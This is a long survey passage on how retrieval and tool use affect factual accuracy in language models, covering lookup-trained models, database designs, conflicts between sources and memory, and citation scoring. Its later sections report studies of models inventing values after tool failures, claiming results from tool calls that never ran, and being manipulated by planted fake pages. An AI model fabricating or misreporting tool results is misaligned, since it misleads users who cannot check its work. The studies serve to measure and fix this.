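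On SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, the model with 135 million parameters scored 18.2% and the one with 360 million scored 21.2%. Training the larger model on web pages as well raised its score to 21.7%. All three used the smaller, Wikipedia-only store. Ordinary models trained on the same text scored between 0.1% and 1.3%, and the improved LMLMs scored about 6%. Feldman and colleagues note that 21.7% is in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. But the benchmark is meant to measure model memory, so this compares a tiny model that can look things up with large ones that cannot. The result is good evidence that lookups help, but it doesn't show that this model is preferable to a large one with a search tool.

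Feldman and colleagues also repeated the comparison with RAG, this time including an ordinary model trained on the same text as Co-LMLM. With RAG, that model beat Co-LMLM on general trivia (42.5% to 36.9%) and on T-REx (86.4% to 54.5%). Co-LMLM won on obscure entities (50.6% to 33.9%) and on SimpleQA Verified (21.7% to 15.3%). The results were therefore still mixed with a fairer baseline, though the RAG system was basic, searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia by keyword. Giving Co-LMLM the retrieved passages as well raised its SimpleQA Verified score to 27.8%, so the two methods seem to find partly different facts.

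Hidden-state queries are also fast, taking about 2 milliseconds to form, compared with about 29 for a variant that writes out a question. That variant scored only 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified. But people can't read hidden-state queries. When an LMLM makes a bad query, an engineer can see that the query was for "Birth Date" instead of "Death Date". With Co-LMLM, the engineer sees a list of numbers and the retrieved span, and has to work out what went wrong from the source document.

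### Starting from an existing knowledge base

Both of these methods build their database by having language models annotate text, so annotation errors can end up in it. When Feldman and colleagues checked 790 of their annotations, 76% were right in every respect and 11% did not mark a new, genuine fact. A hospital or statistics office usually already has a database it trusts and would want the model to use that one.

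*KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) presents a method for this situation and tests it on YAGO, a general knowledge graph with 109 million facts, and PrimeKG, a medical one with 4 million. GPT-5 mini wrote short encyclopaedia-style paragraphs from facts in each graph, with a query before every fact. The researchers then fine-tuned existing Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on these paragraphs, again leaving the returned values out of the loss. This takes far less training than starting from scratch, but the model keeps everything it had already memorised.

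Each relation in the graph, such as "population", has its own token, so the model can't query a relation that doesn't exist, though adding one requires more training. The model writes the relation and the name of the subject, other software works out which entity the name refers to, and the database returns the value. The software then puts the value directly into the sentence, whereas an LMLM has to repeat it in its own text. If the database has no matching fact, the software inserts a failure marker and the model completes the sentence from memory.

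To test whether answers follow the database, Crespin and colleagues replaced the facts about 400 entities with those of other entities of the same type. Paris, for example, might receive London's population, location and area. Without further training, the 4-billion-parameter KARLA model gave the new answer to 96.1% of questions. A system that placed the new facts in the model's input and let it write the answer did so for 87.3%. The gap was widest for the best-known quarter of entities (95.6% against 77.8%), probably because the model's memory of those was strongest. Having software insert the value largely avoids this conflict between the database and the model's memory.

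KARLA's results on ordinary facts are more mixed. It answered 79% to 81% of the PopQA questions correctly, compared with 54% to 59% for the system given the facts in its input, but that system scored slightly higher on biographies at three of the four model sizes. The PopQA figures are not comparable with those for the LMLMs, because Crespin and colleagues replaced ambiguous names with full Wikipedia titles. KARLA also adds a short description of each entity to the prompt, and its PopQA accuracy fell by 13 to 23 points without these descriptions.

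### DataGemma and public statistics

Statistics are harder to look up than birth dates because a figure such as the unemployment rate varies by place and month, and often has more than one value for the same place and month. In 2024 Radhakrishnan and colleagues built two systems, together called DataGemma, to fetch such figures from Data Commons, which then had more than 100,000 statistical variables for US counties but far fewer for places outside the United States. Since September 2025 Google has also offered a server that lets AI agents query Data Commons using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. DataGemma's models are now old, so its error rates are a poor guide to current systems, but its tests are still useful because the team traced the errors to particular steps.

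In the interleaved design, a fine-tuned Gemma model writes a figure from memory and, beside it, a question in English for Data Commons. Software turns the question into a database query and shows the reader both figures. The team tested 7-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models on 101 queries. When Data Commons returned a figure, it was correct in about 58% of cases for both models. The smaller model's own figures were correct in only 5% of cases, and the larger model's in only 17%. Both figures were wrong in 33% of cases for the smaller model and 27% for the larger.

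Based on these figures, software that replaced the model's number with the one from the database would correct a wrong number in 49% to 56% of cases and make a right one wrong in 3% to 7%. That is clearly an improvement, but 58% is well below the 75% threshold for a penalty of 3. A system with that penalty shouldn't quote such a figure without a further check.

Showing both numbers leaves readers to check them, and they may have no way to tell which is right. Outside raters preferred the interleaved answers to the original model's in 62% of comparisons for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that raters may simply have liked answers with more statistics, and fine-tuning had made the models write more of them. Their preferences are therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

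In DataGemma's RAG design, a fine-tuned model breaks the user's query into several simpler questions. Data Commons answers them with tables, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes the answer with the tables in its input. Because the tables can be very long, the input averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000. The statistics quoted in the answers were about 99% accurate, but the inferences were only 72% to 76% accurate. The 99% is not comparable with the 58% for the interleaved design, because graders of that design checked each figure against what the user had asked, while in the RAG design a figure copied correctly from the wrong table would have passed.

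Coverage was low in both designs. In the RAG design, only 24% to 29% of queries received an answer with statistics from Data Commons. But Gemini without the Data Commons tables gave statistics for just 9% of queries, and only 39% of those were accurate. The table shows where the designs failed. Ranges cover the two models tested in each design.

| Step | Interleaved design | RAG design |
|---|---|---|
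| The model wrote a poor question | 7% of returned figures were wrong for this reason | 31–40% of the queries that got no statistics |
| Data Commons had no suitable data | 30–37% of the model's questions | 38–43% of the queries that got no statistics |
| Data Commons misread the question or returned a near match | 21–27% of returned figures were wrong for this reason; 6–19% of questions got no figure | 3–7% of the queries that got no statistics |
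| The model ignored the tables | Does not apply | 8–11% of the queries that got no statistics |
| The model drew a wrong or unsupported conclusion | Not measured | 24–28% of inferences |

Missing data was a leading cause of unanswered queries, and it also contributed to wrong answers. When Data Commons lacked the exact figure, it often returned a related one. A reader who asked about youth unemployment and got the overall rate would see an official number with a reputable source attached. Adding more data would help, and so would a stricter rule that returned nothing unless the variable, place and date all matched.

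The two RAG models also differed in the kind of inference error that followed. With the smaller question-writing model, 22% of inferences went beyond the data and 6% contradicted it, compared with 4% and 20% for the larger one. Gemini wrote the final answers in both cases, and there were only 82 and 123 inferences to grade, so this difference may not mean much.

### Placeholders and written queries

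KARLA needs special training before software can insert values for it, but a capable model can do something similar if it has instructions and the data. In SymGen, a method that Lucas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model receives a set of records and writes text with references to their fields instead of copying the values. Software then fills in the references. For the invented unemployment answer, the model might write:

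> Unemployment in the county was {county.march.rate}, below the state average of {state.march.rate}.

The software would replace the two references with 4.1% and 4.3%. The model can't misquote either number, and a reader can click on a number to see the field it came from. But the model wrote the word "below" itself, so that word could be wrong. If statisticians revised the county's rate to 4.4%, the software would update the number, and the sentence would then say that 4.4% was below 4.3%. To prevent this, the designer can make the comparison a placeholder too, and have the software compute it from the two rates.

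The model can still refer to the wrong field. If it referred to the seasonally adjusted state rate (4.3%) instead of the unadjusted one (3.9%), the result would be an accurate number in a false comparison, even if software chose the word "below".

Text-to-SQL systems face the same problem with larger databases. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. The model reads the user's question and a description of the tables, and writes a query for the database to run. For the state's March rate, it might write:

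`SELECT rate FROM rates WHERE place = 'state' AND month = 'March'`

If the table has separate rows for the adjusted and unadjusted rates, this query returns both, and software that takes only the first row may report 4.3%. The query needed another condition, such as `AND adjusted = 'no'`. The database did what the query specified, and an automatic test of whether the query runs would find nothing wrong. But anyone who knows SQL can see that the condition is missing, which is an advantage over a query that consists of a hidden state.

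### What stays with the model

| Design | What the model provides | How the value reaches the reader |
|---|---|---|
| LMLM | An entity and a relation in words | The model repeats the returned value |
| Co-LMLM | A marker, whose hidden state is the query | The model repeats the returned span |
| KARLA | A relation token and the name of a subject | Software inserts it |
| DataGemma, interleaved | A question in English and its own figure | Software shows it beside the model's figure |
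| DataGemma, RAG | Several questions in English | The model quotes it from a table |
| SymGen | References to fields | Software inserts it |
| Text-to-SQL | A database query | Software displays it, or the model reports it |

In each of these designs, the database can supply a value, but the model chooses what to ask for and writes the sentence around the answer, so a correct value can still end up in a false claim. Having software insert the value prevents copying errors, but these seem to be rare. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 PopQA questions, of which their web-trained model got 45 wrong. In 32 of these, the lookup returned a span without the answer. In 12, the model never looked up what the question asked for. In the remaining one, it had the right span but failed to state the answer.

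One of the 12 errors was on a question about who wrote the screenplay for the silent film *Mary's Ankle*. The model looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its screenwriter. Forcing a lookup before each answer fixed half of the 12 errors and raised the score on SimpleQA Verified from 21.7% to 27.6%. Across all 1,399 PopQA questions, it corrected 101 answers but spoiled 63 that had been right.

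Choosing the relation is harder than naming the subject. On text about YAGO entities, KARLA's models named the right subject more than 99% of the time but chose the right relation only 87% to 91% of the time. On the medical graph, which has only 18 relations, they chose the right one 95% to 98% of the time. A small set of clearly distinct relations therefore makes queries more reliable, but it limits what the system can look up.

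Sometimes a user's question matches more than one record. When Feldman and colleagues' model had to name the author of *Rage*, it found Bob Woodward, who did write a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. At least five books share the title. A better search can't determine which one the user means, so the system should ask or mention the alternatives.

The model also has to interpret what the database returns. In a sample biography of the Japanese footballer Ko Itakura, an LMLM queried the year he joined his club. The database returned the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and the model wrote "2013". The year must have come from the model's memory, since the returned value did not contain one, but it appears right after a lookup that seems to have succeeded. Software could catch this error by checking that a query for a year returns a year, but a year that belonged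 to a different event would be harder to catch.

Records with several values raise a related problem. If a query has more than one answer, KARLA picks one at random. That is harmless when the sentence says that Elvis Presley won a Grammy Award, because any of his awards would fit. It is unsuitable for a county's unemployment rate, because the sentence has to give the month and method behind the number. A database for statistics should therefore return the date, unit and definition with each value, and the software should put at least the date into the text.

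When the database has no answer, the model supplies the fact from memory unless the designer prevents it. Both Co-LMLM and KARLA allow this. To test the fallback, Crespin and colleagues made every query fail, and their models answered only 18% to 27% of the PopQA questions correctly. Even at 27%, guessing is better than declining only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.4 times the benefit of a right one. KARLA's failure marker shows which claims came from memory, so a stricter system could use it to decline or to label the claim as unchecked.

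Databases take over conclusions less than any other part. Some conclusions are calculations. DataGemma's incomplete top five was avoidable, for example, because a database can sort countries and return the first five. A database can also compute sums, differences and changes over time, and designers should move as many of these calculations as they can out of the model. Other conclusions need evidence that the query never requested, such as a count of residents by age and occupation to support a remark about young professionals. For the person in the invented example, a careful system could look up vacancies and recent hiring in the county, but it would still have to judge whether they made this a good time for that person to look for work.

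## Retrieved documents and tool results that conflict with the model's memory

A database usually returns one value or none, but a document search can return several passages, some of which may be wrong. The language model that reads them also has its own memory of the subject. RAG therefore adds a second source of facts, and the system needs a rule for choosing between the two when they disagree. If the designer doesn't set one, the outcome depends on the model's training.

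### Why no fixed rule is safe

| | Memory is right | Memory is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source is right | They agree, so either will do | Follow the source |
| Source is wrong | Follow memory | Find another source or decline |

A system that always follows its sources will repeat a spoof article even if the model could have recalled the truth. One that always follows memory will give last year's unemployment rate even when this year's is in its input. Both rules fail when memory and source are both wrong, and the error is hard to notice when they agree. A mistake copied across many websites can be in both the training text and the search results, so it looks like a fact that has been confirmed twice independently.

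The better choice depends on how reliable each supplier is for the claim at hand. Let m be the chance that memory is right and a the chance that the source is right, and assume that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the source is right rather than memory are

a(1 − m) : m(1 − a)

For the county's March rate, the invented accuracy figures used earlier were 10% for memory and 96% for the database, so when the two disagree, the odds are 216 to 1 in favour of the database. For the capital of France, the figures were 99% for memory and 98% for the database, so the odds are about 2 to 1 in favour of memory. At those odds, memory is right only about 67% of the time, and a system with a penalty of 3 for wrong answers needs to be 75% sure before it answers. So even if both sources are nearly always right, a disagreement between them can be a reason to consult a third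 source or decline to answer.

### What models do when a document contradicts them

Researchers call a clash between the supplied text and the model's memory a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists two other kinds. In an inter-context conflict, the retrieved passages contradict one another. In an intra-memory conflict, the model gives different answers to rephrasings of the same question.

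*ClashEval* (2024) tested how models that are now old handled conflicts between supplied documents and their own memory. It altered the documents and examined questions on which only the document or only the model's memory was right. When only the document was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus both followed it about 90% of the time. When only memory was right, GPT-4o followed the false document in 61% of cases and kept its correct answer in 33%, while Claude Opus followed the false document in 31% and kept its correct answer in 59%. Opus therefore seems to have been better at telling good documents from bad ones, not just more likely to rely on its memory. The comparison is rough because the models did not all remember the same facts.

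Other experiments have produced very different rates. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in a passage, the model kept its remembered answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that supported the false answer, and models followed the text 96% of the time. With 50 to 100 passages in the input, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that models answered from memory in fewer than 3.6% of cases. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes the gap between the first two results to the quality of the evidence. This is worrying, because anyone who wants to mislead a system can write fluent text and publish a lot of it.

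Newer models can fail the same way. In a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, also cited in *Three Regimes*, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% on tasks that required its own knowledge, but only 33.7% when the input included highly plausible text that conflicted with that knowledge.

A model may ignore a good source when the fact in question changes over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments by Marjanovic and colleagues in which supplied text was least likely to change a model's answer about facts that change over time or are in dispute. This property predicted the model's resistance better than the fact's popularity, which some earlier RAG systems used as a guide. This is probably because the training text contains several versions of such facts. If current models behave the same way, they are hardest to correct on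 facts like monthly unemployment rates, for which their memory is least reliable.

Engineers have looked for a part of the network they could adjust to make a model favour either its memory or the supplied text. Yu and colleagues (2023) found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, promoted the supplied text and others promoted memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found that a head can change roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Adjusting one head is therefore not a dependable way to enforce a rule about which source the model should follow.

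### Whether the retrieved text contains the answer

Retrieved text often doesn't answer the question, so it doesn't contradict the model's memory. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

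A web page that gives the wrong rate for the right county and month still passes the test, so a sufficient context isn't necessarily one the model should follow. The test helps separate failures of retrieval from failures of reading. After a wrong answer, a better search might have helped if the context was insufficient, whereas the model misused the context if it was both sufficient and accurate.

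Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then used it to sort questions from three standard test sets. One of these, Musique, has questions that require combining several facts. In Musique, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient context, even though the test set includes the supporting passages.

Adding documents raised overall accuracy but made the models decline to answer less often. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and only 18.6% with them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share fell from 84.1% to 52%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text may increase a model's confidence. The models correctly answered some of the questions they no longer declined, but they often gave wrong answers when the context was insufficient.

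Declining to answer whenever the context is insufficient would discard many good answers, since leading models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes the answer was already in the model's memory, and sometimes the text supplied a missing link or cleared up an ambiguity in the question. A few correct answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions.

Joren and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's own estimate that it was right. The system declined to answer when the combined score was too low. For the same share of questions answered, this raised the proportion of correct answers by up to 10 percentage points compared with using the model's confidence alone. On Musique it did not help the weakest model, Gemma 27B, which got few answers right to begin with. The operator can also adjust the threshold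 according to the harm a wrong answer would do, without retraining the language model.

In the invented unemployment answer, the context was insufficient for the comparison because it lacked the note on seasonal adjustment. A rater that didn't know there were two kinds of rate would probably still have judged the context sufficient, because the comparison seems to need only the figures 4.1 and 4.3.

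### Tool results that the model misreports

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested what models write when a tool returns nothing usable. The study used 1,024 requests for exact values, such as an account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin level, from 16 kinds of fictional internal system. The model had to call the tool, and every call failed in one of eight ways. All the records were invented, so the model could not answer from memory either.

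The main analysis used the 688 requests that the tools were meant to handle. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly to 14.1% of them, by the researchers' definition. In nearly all of these cases, it invented a value or presented corrupted content as the answer, without a warning. In one case, it declined but gave a false reason.

The rate of dishonest responses depended mainly on whether the tool reported its failure. When instructed to base answers on the tool's output, the model never responded dishonestly if the tool returned an error status. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", the dishonest rate was 45.3%. It was 23.3% for corrupted values and 18.6% for outdated or unavailable ones. This suggests a fix outside the model, since ordinary software can check each result for a usable value and change a false "ok" to an explicit error before the model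 reads it.

Sethi and colleagues tested a different fix by adding one sentence to the prompt that required the model to write whether retrieval was OK or had FAILED before answering. The dishonest rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. At least 99.7% of these declarations were accurate, so software could search for the word FAILED and block any value that followed. None of the nine agent frameworks they audited had an instruction for failed tools. Developers build agents on these ready-made frameworks, so many products may have the same gap. The main test used an older model, though, and current models may have lower rates.

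Models can also report the result of a call that never happened. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, studied 13 agents, built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0% to 42.5% of runs. The harness, the software that carries out the model's calls, caused much of this. Some models wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, and the harness accepted the answer without running the call. Developers can prevent this by ending the model's turn as soon as it has written a call.

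Invented tool results are hard to detect from the answer alone. In one sample, most of the human annotators accepted eight answers containing plausible results that no tool had returned. Much like ordinary users, the annotators could check each answer only against a description of the task.

The remedy is to keep the record outside the model. The software that runs the tools can log every call with its arguments and result, then compare the figures in the answer with the log. Gurram's validator does this without a language model, using fixed patterns to pick out values such as temperatures, prices and dates. Gurram also cites earlier work on signed receipts, which a system can use to detect references to tool results that never existed.

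A logged call can still be the wrong call. Gurram changed one argument in an agent's first call before it ran, such as replacing London with Manchester. The agent could recover only by noticing the mismatch in the result and trying again. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, and by 44.7 points in runs where the altered call ran without errors. Every value in such an answer may match a logged result, so a checker also has to compare the logged arguments with the user's request. Choosing the wrong relation in a structured lookup causes the same problem.

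### Accurate reports of bad sources

A source can be false even if the system has found, read and reported it correctly. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in circulation. In August 2025, the ten leading chatbots repeated falsehoods 35% of the time, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate had doubled in a year, during which the companies gave chatbots access to the web and had them decline fewer prompts. These changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions, but also allowed a chatbot that used to decline to repeat false claims from a page that a disinformation network had published for chatbots to find.

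The British fact-checking charity Full Fact published the results of a longer-running test on 28 August 2026. From February, its reporters put neutrally worded questions to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing a fact check and again afterwards. They identified 39 major errors in the first five months. Most concerned images or videos, such as an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair window that several models called real, and these errors may have little to do with bad documents. In one case, though, a Gemini model cited fake news articles as evidence for its claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concerns about the mayor's policies. If the model took the claim from those articles, it reported its sources accurately and the error came from them.

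Good sources helped in the second round of questions, but not reliably. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly after the fact check appeared. Two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated image of Earth as a photograph from the Artemis II mission. Grok's answer no longer included a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but it incorrectly stated that he was not mayor of New York.

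Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. It also used the companies' developer interfaces, which OpenAI said was not the typical consumer experience. OpenAI also objected that prompts with links to social media posts differ from prompts with the actual images. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so some of the fact checks would already have been online.

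Shopping advice has a similar problem, and there a bad source can cost the user money. Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in September 2026, and The Verge reported the results. Podqi asked questions such as which websites are best for buying a brand and what the brand's regional sites are (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

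*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 9% of 6,795 answers included a risky site. Of those answers, 57% recommended the site, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% advised against it, so roughly one in twenty of all answers recommended a risky shop. Podqi counted sites as risky if they impersonated a brand, sold suspected counterfeits or were abandoned web addresses. An abandoned address may be harmless today, but a fraudster can buy it later and receive customers from old recommendations.

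Questions about regional shops and international delivery produced risky addresses 16% of the time. When a brand had no regional site, the chatbots sometimes made one up, which is the model's error rather than its sources'. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds of testing, so any figure may soon be out of date.

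Podqi sells protection against this kind of fraud, so it has an interest in finding a lot of it. It also used prepared questions, and its results don't show how many real shoppers followed a bad link or lost money. In *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, the security company Netcraft, which has a similar interest, found malicious links in 1.7% of AI responses about the login pages of large banks and retail brands. Netcraft's lower rate is compatible with Podqi's, since Netcraft asked about large companies and Podqi defined risk more broadly.

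### How systems rank sources

The retriever in a RAG system usually ranks passages by how closely their words or meaning match the query. A fake shop that copies a brand's name and product descriptions can therefore score as well as the real one. Web search engines add signs of reputation, such as links from other sites. Designers can also favour recent pages, restrict searches to approved sites or check how many sources agree. The language model then weighs the passages it receives. Landymore notes that chatbots reveal little about how they produce their answers, so outsiders mostly test the ranking by planting false information and seeing what happens.

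Most systems do poorly on such tests. In Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, a false investigation on Medium, where anyone can publish, competed with a brand's official FAQ. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all repeated the Medium article's made-up founder and location. Another model never repeated the falsehoods but never used the official pages either. Ahrefs sells search marketing tools, and its test was small, covering only one brand, but it is striking that so many systems made the same mistake.

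A newer model did better in an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl. Fractl placed an invented company alongside five real competitors in simulated search results (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). Six of nine models recommended the invented company in 94% to 100% of runs, and two recommended it less often or added caveats. Only the newest, Claude Fable 5, consistently left it out and explained that it could not verify the company. This suggests that a capable model can treat gaps in its memory as a reason to doubt a source. The same caution could exclude a real company that opened after the model's training ended, unless the model can search for independent evidence.

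Counting how many sources agree helps only if they are independent. Suppose a yes-or-no claim is in dispute, the model's memory is 90% reliable and each web page is 80% reliable. If one page contradicts memory, the odds are 9 to 4 in favour of memory. If two independent pages contradict it, the odds are 16 to 9 in favour of the pages. But if the second page copied the first, it adds no evidence, and the system should still follow memory. Copies are easy to produce, so a system that counts them as independent sources is easy to manipulate.

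The model's memory also affects which source it follows. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested models on conflicting evidence in more than one language. They were most accurate when their memory of the fact was right in both languages and least accurate when it was wrong in both, so good sources were least effective when the models most needed correcting. The language of the question also influenced which evidence they chose, because it activated what they remembered in that language. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) finds that current methods for settling conflicts remain biased towards either the supplied text or memory.

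For some claims, such as a county's unemployment rate or a registration deadline, designers can avoid most of the ranking problem by having the system take the fact only from the office that publishes it. A maintained list of brands' verified web addresses would do the same for shoppers, especially those looking for the small brands that the chatbots handled worst. Other questions, such as whether this is a good time to look for work, have no official answer. If credible sources disagree on such a question, the system should report the disagreement instead of presenting one source's view as fact.

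## Whether a cited source supports the claim

AI systems that search the web usually cite sources so that readers can check the claims. This helps only if the cited source supports the claim, and audits have repeatedly found that it often doesn't. It is harder to say how often, because auditors use different rules for what counts as support, and the same answer can score well under one rule and badly under another.

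### An exact standard

The "According to P, s" test from Rashkin and colleagues is part of a longer definition, which they call "attributable to identified sources". A sentence meets this standard if four conditions hold:

1. The system provides one or more parts P of a collection of sources, such as paragraphs from web pages or entries in a knowledge graph.
2. A reader can tell what the sentence means in its context.
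3. The sentence, rewritten so that it makes sense alone, is a statement and not a question.
4. An ordinary listener would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that the rewritten sentence is true according to P.

The reply "he was 25 years old" can't be interpreted without its context. After a question about George Harrison's first solo album, it means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage with his date of birth (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this, even though the number 25 doesn't appear in it. A cited source can also have several parts. The running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, support a total of 558 minutes for the trilogy, but only for a reader who knows that these three films make it up.

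People differ in this kind of background knowledge, so Rashkin and colleagues had five people judge each example and used the majority view. Before the judges saw the source, they had to decide whether the sentence made sense, because people who can see the source tend to overlook gaps in the sentence.

Under this standard, an output fails if it contains even one unsupported detail, uses misleading wording, or leaves out important context. The result also depends on how much of the source the judge reads. The comparison in the invented unemployment answer passes if the judge sees only the retrieved figures, but fails if the judge also reads the press release's note on seasonal adjustment.

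### Scoring an answer by hand

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) defines two scores for support, citation recall and citation precision, for a benchmark called ALCE. Researchers still use these scores, and *Wyvern* (2026) uses essentially the same formulas.

Suppose an answer has N sentences and sentence sᵢ cites the set of sources Cᵢ. Let φ(P, s) be 1 if the sources in P, read together, fully support s. Let it be 0 if they don't, or if P is empty. Then

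citation recall = (1/N) · Σᵢ φ(Cᵢ, sᵢ)

This is the share of sentences that have full support from their own citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that count as useful. A citation c in sentence sᵢ counts if

φ(Cᵢ, sᵢ) = 1 and [φ(c, sᵢ) = 1 or φ(Cᵢ without c, sᵢ) = 0]

The citations must together support the sentence, and citation c must either support it alone or be needed for the others to support it.

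Here is another invented answer for the person in the unnamed county, with letters for the sources:

> The county's unemployment rate was 4.1% in March (A). The county's rate was 0.2 points above the state's (A, B). The county's rate had fallen by half a point since January (A, C, D). A local warehouse plans to hire 200 people in May (B).

Source A is the county's table for March (4.1%), B is the state's table for March (3.9%), and C is the county's table for January (4.6%). D is a news story that gives the county's March rate and describes the warehouse's plans. All the rates are unadjusted, and all four sentences are true.

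| Sentence | Do its sources together support it? | Citations that count under ALCE | If partial support counts | If each source must support the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rate in March | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Comparison with the state | Yes | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| 3. Fall since January | Yes | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4. Warehouse jobs | No | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
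| **Whole answer** | **3 of 4 (75%)** | **4 of 7 (57%)** | **6 of 7 (86%)** | **1 of 7 (14%)** |

Neither table cited in Sentence 2 supports the comparison alone, but removing either one leaves a rate missing, so ALCE counts both.

Sentence 3 shows the problem with partial support. A and D both give the March rate, so the sentence would still be supported if either one were removed. ALCE rejects both, even though the sentence needs one of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their formula wrongly penalises partial support, but they knew of no model in 2023 that could detect it reliably. Their human raters credited any source that supported at least part of a sentence, provided that the sources together supported all of it. Under that rule, the invented answer scores 86%.

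In the last column, an auditor checks each source separately, and the answer scores only 14%, although three of its four sentences have full support. Two of the audits described below check sources this way.

The choice of rule also affects the scores of real systems. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored GPT-3.5 at 39.5% with ALCE's precision formula and 72.3% with a revised one. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a looser rule that counts a source if it supports some of the sentence's key points. It also does not require citations for introductions and transitions, but gives an uncited factual claim a recall of zero.

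An answer can have high citation recall and still leave out most of the facts it should contain. When Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result, citation recall was 98.7%, but the answers contained only 18.9% of the facts they should have, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's. Choosing answers by their score also inflates the score. On the same questions, picking the best of four ChatGPT answers by automatic recall raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6.

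### True claims with the wrong source

Sentence 4 is true, but it gets no credit because its citation leads to a table of state unemployment rates. The formulas score it the same as a claim the model made up, which would have to be removed, but sentence 4 only needs its citation changed from B to D.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, separated these errors in three open-source deep research systems, which search the web in many steps and write a long report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, about 85% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembled the report. Only about 31% of that agent's errors were statements its input did not support. In the rest, the input supported the statement, but the citations were missing or incomplete, or the agent had relied on notes that had no citations. The model that sorted the errors agreed with human labels on 76% of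 a sample of 50 sentences, so the split is approximate.

Finding the right source is especially hard for numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers that AI research agents wrote using figures from thousands of machine-written results. Many different quantities in these results have the same value, so a match doesn't prove that the figure came from the right entry. Unemployment rates have the same problem, because several counties may have a rate of 4.1% in the same month.

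### Citing while writing, citing afterwards and quoting

A model can write citations as it writes the answer, or a separate step can add them to a finished draft. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four methods of each kind by checking their citations against reference lists. They define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. They define coverage as the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer, not the share of facts that a source can return.

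| Test set | While writing: correctness | While writing: coverage | Afterwards: correctness | Afterwards: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER (fact checking) | 94% | 27% | 75% | 74% |
| ALCE (general questions) | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness, but the trade-off is clear only on FEVER. On ALCE, citing afterwards did better on both measures, and on the other two datasets correctness was about equal.

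The FEVER result is also hard to interpret. A harmonic mean of 94% requires a recall of at least 89%, yet coverage, which has almost the same definition as recall, was 27%. Perhaps the team calculated correctness only for claims that received a citation. If so, the method that cites while writing left most claims uncited but was nearly always right when it did cite. That would suit a service where a wrong citation is worse than a missing one.

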